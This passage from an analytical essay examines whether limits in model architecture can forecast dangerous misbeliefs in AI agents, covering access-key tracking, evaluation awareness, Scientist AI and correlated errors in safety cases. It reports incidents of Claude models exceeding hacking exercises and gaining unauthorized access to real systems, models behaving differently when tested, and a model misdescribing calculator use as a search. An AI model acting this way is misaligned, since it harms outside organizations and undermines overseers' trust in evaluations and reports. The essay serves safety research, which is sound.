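| Sampling | Judgments move towards 50%, and a statement and its negation still sum to 1 | Yes, in work on people | Zhu and Griffiths found the expected pattern of incoherence; Li and colleagues found average sums of 0.74 and 1.05 | Yes; noise or cautious answers could explain the first result, and the method of reading beliefs affects the second |
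| Cost of updating | Models underuse evidence and keep the prior at full weight | Yes, in work on people | Ilanyan and Jain found underuse of an opponent's actions but also neglect of base rates | Yes; the model may have learned little about how opponents bet |
| Training objective | Models make more errors when the correct answer is improbable text | Yes for o1; the first tests appeared with the prediction | GPT-4 and o1 were both more accurate in more probable cases | The prediction is itself based on training data |

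Of the architectural predictions, the one based on bandwidth has the best record on language models. Those about depth and attention rest on more precise mathematics but have succeeded mainly in small networks trained on a single task.

No one has used these theories to calculate a number from a language model's layers, heads or state size and then found that number in the model's beliefs. The theories also don't predict several of the departures described above, including poor priors, the effect of question order on Claude's answers, and the opposite biases that Li and colleagues found when they read Qwen's beliefs in two ways.

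## Whether forecasts could flag dangerous misbeliefs

A model does little harm by recommending the wrong flight, but agents, which are models that take actions such as editing files or running commands, can do real damage when they act on a false belief. The table lists five kinds of belief where an error could be dangerous, along with the limit most likely to cause each error.

| Belief about | A dangerous error | Limit that could cause it | Is there a link? |
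|---|---|---|---|
| The state of a system the agent is changing | Deleting the live copy of a database instead of the spare | Fixed number of layers | Shown in small networks, plausible in language models |
| What the agent may do | Using a permission that someone has withdrawn | Limited memory and communication | Plausible |
| The chance of a rare disaster | Treating a one-in-10,000 risk as one in a million | Cost of sampling | Plausible, but theories disagree about the direction |
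| Whether it is in a test | Taking real people for simulated ones | None known | Absent |
| Its own reliability | Being certain of an answer that it gives up under mild pressure | None known | Absent |

When an agent with limited memory forgets an exception to its permissions, it falls back on the general rule. An agent that is allowed to edit most of the folders on a server could come to believe that it is allowed to edit a forbidden one. If almost every folder were forbidden, the same loss would make the agent too cautious. Engineers can therefore choose the direction of the error by choosing the default rule, although nobody has tested this in a language model.

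Training does little to correct a network's beliefs about rare disasters. If the true chance of a disaster is one in 10,000 and a network puts it at one in a million, the mistake adds only about 0.0005 bits to its expected loss per prediction. Theories of limited computation also don't settle whether the network will overestimate or underestimate the chance. A reasoner who imagines five outcomes and reports the fraction that are disasters will nearly always report zero, but with the Bayesian Sampler's correction, the same reasoner reports about 14% on average.

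Beliefs about reliability seem to depend mostly on training. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. Some doubt is reasonable, because other people's answers are evidence, but a model with good grounds for certainty should not abandon two thirds of its correct answers. The model was more likely to keep a correct answer when it also answered related questions correctly, and a new training method reduced the fragility of newly learned facts by about 30%. Neither result points to a limit on layers or memory.

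### A forecast about access rights

Forecasts from architecture are best suited to errors in beliefs about the state of a changing system. Suppose five engineers each hold one of five digital keys, and one key controls a company's live systems. The engineers often trade duties and swap keys, and the log records only which two people swapped each time. An agent knows who held the live key at the start. It reads the log and must say at once who holds that key now.

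This is the same problem as tracking a ball under five cups, with people in place of the cups. Unless TC0 equals NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer correctly in a single pass for logs of every length. Allowing only swaps doesn't remove the difficulty, because four or fewer swaps can produce any rearrangement of five keys.

A short calculation gives the direction and size of the error. If every pair of engineers is equally likely to swap, the live key stays where it is 60% of the time and moves to each of the other four people 10% of the time. An observer who knows only the first holder should believe that this person still has the key after *n* swaps with probability

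$$0.2+0.8\times 0.5^n .$$

After ten swaps, this is 20.1%. A network that fails to follow any ten swaps in a row can therefore do little better than assign each engineer a 20% probability.

Suppose Ben, a contractor who should never hold the live key, now has it. The network gives a 20% probability that he has it, when the correct answer is 100%, and gives about the same probability for everyone else. A security check that asked about one person at a time and raised an alarm above 50% would never detect the problem.

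The failure should appear when the agent answers immediately and the log is longer than its layers can handle. Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line applies only to their small networks, so a forecaster would have to test the agent on short logs first. If its accuracy began to fall after 12 swaps, the forecaster could predict about 20% accuracy at 200 swaps before running the longer test. Predicting a 20% *belief* is safe only for a network trained with log loss on such logs. A language model might instead very confidently name the last person mentioned.

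The test needs a second set of logs, equally long, with the new holder of the live key recorded in every entry. The answer is then in the latest entry, so the model's depth should not matter. If accuracy falls on both sets, the cause is probably the length of the text or poor retrieval. If it falls only on the swap logs, fine-tuning the model on long swap logs would help show whether its depth or its training caused the error.

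The agent could write down the holder after every swap, but mistakes accumulate. If each update is correct 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through 1,000 swaps without a mistake is 37%. It is safer to store the current holder in the company's access system and have the agent look up the name before each action. This replaces a long calculation with a lookup, provided that the record is correct and the agent consults it.

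Real access logs usually state who gained or lost a right, as the second set of logs does, so the forecast covers an uncommon kind of record. Such records could still occur in practice. For example, some companies keep two copies of a service and switch which one is live at each release. If a log records only the switches, working out which copy is live requires knowing whether the number of switches is odd or even. This is the PARITY problem, which transformers struggle to learn on long inputs.

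### Suspecting a test

Developers test models in staged situations before release, and a model that recognizes a test might behave better than it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports on such tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published it. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

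The model *was* in an evaluation, so its suspicion was correct and the 96% figure does not measure an error. The figure is the share of runs in which the suspicion came up, not how probable the model took it to be. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's own audit found signs in only 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices.

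To call such a belief an error, an analyst needs to know how common tests are among the situations the model encounters and how strongly the available evidence separates tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for the latter, based on asking GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, but also 5.38% of the real conversations.

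With these rates, Bayes' rule gives very different answers for different base rates:

| Share of situations that are tests | Chance that a situation labelled "test" is one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

A model that was 95% sure of being in a test could therefore be exactly right or badly overconfident, on the same evidence.

The base rate also depends on the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models as research assistants inside an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. The researchers note that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks they want to test, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. When the same set-up imitated ordinary coding work, the models could barely tell it from real use, and the best model was right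 62% of the time. A good reasoner should therefore stay close to the base rate for ordinary coding, but may be correct to strongly suspect a test when it has an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

The model may also be more suspicious than it says. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. On a test of destructive actions during coding, the translations showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned any. The rate was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong.

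A clearer error occurred in July 2026, when UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. When UK AISI then recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). In the original incident, the model was being tested, but the people it affected were real. A model that takes being in a test to mean that the people involved are not real will make this mistake whenever a test affects the outside world.

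The evidence can also be false. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The exercise instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. An ideal reasoner who trusted the instructions would have started with the same false belief. No theory based on a model's layers, heads or memory predicts either kind of error.

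It is also uncertain how much these suspicions change behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and others in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour, but it also cites a model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests. cheema complains that Anthropic did not publish the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2.

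### Scientist AI and its approximate posterior

Good Bayesian beliefs are desirable in most AI systems, but in Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, they are part of the safety argument. UK AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* describes it as a system that tracks its uncertainty explicitly and has a strictly limited role. It would treat statements in ordinary language as hidden variables and assign them probabilities, so a user could ask what the system believes instead of getting what a person would be likely to say.

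The proposal relies on generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet learns to produce each answer with a probability proportional to its reward, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a network towards the answer with the highest reward. If the reward for an explanation is its prior probability times the likelihood of the evidence, the ideal GFlowNet samples explanations from the Bayesian posterior.

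Suppose three explanations of some data have rewards of 6, 3 and 1, and only the third implies that a planned action is dangerous. A perfect GFlowNet produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so it estimates a 10% chance of danger. A network that always picks the best explanation estimates a zero chance. A real GFlowNet has limited size, and if it never learns to produce the third explanation, it produces the other two 67% and 33% of the time and also estimates a zero chance. A company that blocked every action with more than a 5% estimated chance of harm would then allow this one.

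Scientist AI uses amortized inference, so it is subject to all the errors that can occur when a network approximates a posterior. It needs some assurance that the network doesn't lose the explanations that matter for safety, which a small average error doesn't provide. A theory of where limited networks err could help provide that assurance.

UK AISI lists checking the fit as an open problem, because it is hard to sample from the ideal distribution for comparison. In the example, an analyst can calculate the reward of any explanation the network produces and confirm that one with a reward of 6 appears twice as often as one with a reward of 3. The faulty network passes this check, since 67% is about twice 33%, but the check cannot detect an explanation that never appears. Training several copies may not reveal the missing explanation either, if the architecture makes all of them lose the same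 one.

The agenda also includes the questions of what language the prior should use and how to keep hypotheses consistent, both internally and with one another. Forecasts based on architecture can't resolve these questions. A network could match its posterior perfectly and still be dangerously wrong because its prior gave the true explanation almost no weight.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

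The institute's agenda includes a related problem that Wu and Hilton posed in 2025. An analyst has a model and an exact description of the inputs it will receive, and must estimate the probability that the output has some yes-or-no property when that probability is too small to find by random sampling. Here the analyst is estimating the model's behaviour, whereas the earlier example concerned the model's own belief about a disaster. UK AISI cares about this problem because a system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the rare cases where supervisors would miss it.

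Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million random conversations would have a 9.5% chance of containing at least one failure. They suggest oversampling the risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling.

A forecast based on a model's architecture could help testers choose which inputs to oversample. Suppose long swap logs appear in one conversation in a million, and the agent names the wrong key holder in 10% of those, for an overall rate of one in 10 million. A tester with the forecast could run 1,000 long logs, find about 100 errors and multiply the 10% error rate by one in a million to estimate the overall rate. This works only for failures that the forecast covers, and only if the tester knows how common such logs are. It seems a realistic use for forecasts whose exact numbers nobody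 trusts yet, though it doesn't solve Wu and Hilton's general problem.

### How shared errors make a safety case overconfident

Developers increasingly use AI agents for research on AI safety, and may come to rely on them to judge whether the next model is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to cause harm. They imagine agents and people producing an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective).

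Much of this work involves judgments that people cannot reliably check, such as how far a result from a small experiment applies to a deployed model. An agent trained on people's approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes will be those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, or use arguments that no person can follow. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but here they might be discovered only after a developer had released a dangerous model.

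Correct results can mislead too, if an assessment counts the same evidence several times. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest a model is safe but depend on the same assumption. Suppose the chance of scheming is 20% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. Treating the papers as independent lowers the chance to about 1 in 4,100. If they are really ten versions of one result, the chance should fall only to 11%, so the assessment understates it by a factor of about 450.

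Agents share an architecture, as well as weights and training data. Errors caused by an architectural limit recur in every copy of a network, so asking ten copies to check one another would not remove them. If analysts could forecast such errors, they could at least treat the ten opinions as one on the affected questions. Agents might also treat correlated variables as independent, as the small transformers studied by Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues did early in training, though those networks are very different from agents that write safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of correlated events, which would show whether they make this mistake.

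In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking exercises. The incidents show that the evidence behind the earlier estimate was incomplete, though they don't prove that the estimate was unreasonable.

### Predicting failures from past results

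An alternative is to ignore the architecture and predict failures from earlier tests. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had a language model follow written rules to score more than 16,000 questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, specialist knowledge and volume of work. They then gave the questions to 15 models and trained a simple statistical predictor for each to estimate the model's chance of answering a given question correctly.

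The measure of accuracy was the AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. The average was 0.84 on questions similar to those used to build the predictor, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

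Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which describes the version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on unfamiliar tasks. This looks very much like the 2025 paper's AUROC for the two models, 0.88 and 0.87, which came from familiar kinds of question. AUROC is not the percentage of predictions that are right. Raw accuracy would in any case be a weak test. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success for it would have been right 84% of the time.

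Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a method that is more directly relevant to safety. They took real conversations with an older model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often the new model misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the rates in real use. Across three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time.

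Even so, the forecasting method was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. Its largest error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of the difference to a mismatch between the simulated and real environments.

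These results are still far ahead of anything architectural theory has achieved for language models. But the test-based methods rely on new situations resembling old ones. Replaying earlier conversations won't reveal the failure if none of them contained a log of 200 swaps. Such a log might score as demanding on the scales of Zhou and colleagues, but the score wouldn't show why an equally long log that names each new holder should be easy. A forecaster could use past results to estimate ordinary failure rates and theory to choose unfamiliar cases to test.

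### Objections

Critics can point out that written reasoning and tools change the limits. An agent that looks up the key holder makes no error of depth, and agents already use tools constantly. Even without written reasoning, models are improving quickly, so a failure length measured on last year's model may be useless now. 凤凰网科技 reports that in UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra worked without written steps and solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The most any earlier model had managed was about six minutes.

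This is a good reason to date every forecast and repeat the measurements for each new model. The forecasts are still useful because an agent has to decide whether to consult the record, and it may make that decision in a single pass. If it is wrongly confident that it knows who holds the key, it may not check. Engineers can use the forecast to decide where to make the lookup compulsory.

A second objection is that data and incentives cause most of the errors that matter. The five beliefs in the table largely support this, since only the first has a demonstrated connection to architecture, and only in small networks. False instructions misled Claude about its internet connection, and grading that rewards guesses encourages models to sound more certain than they are. Forecasts from architecture would have predicted neither problem. Their narrower advantage is that they can identify, before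 anyone trains the model, errors that more data of the same kind would not remove on long enough inputs.

The objection about aims is harder to answer, because a model can do harm without any false belief. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations even though, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Better inference would not have prevented those attacks, and even a perfect forecast of misbeliefs would have given no warning of them.

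Such a forecast could still help investigators after a model attacks someone. If the model's reasoning describes the victim as simulated, they have to decide whether it made an honest mistake. No known limit on layers, memory or bandwidth would stop a model from answering a short question about whether its targets are real. If the model answers that question correctly, a limit on inference is a poor explanation for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.
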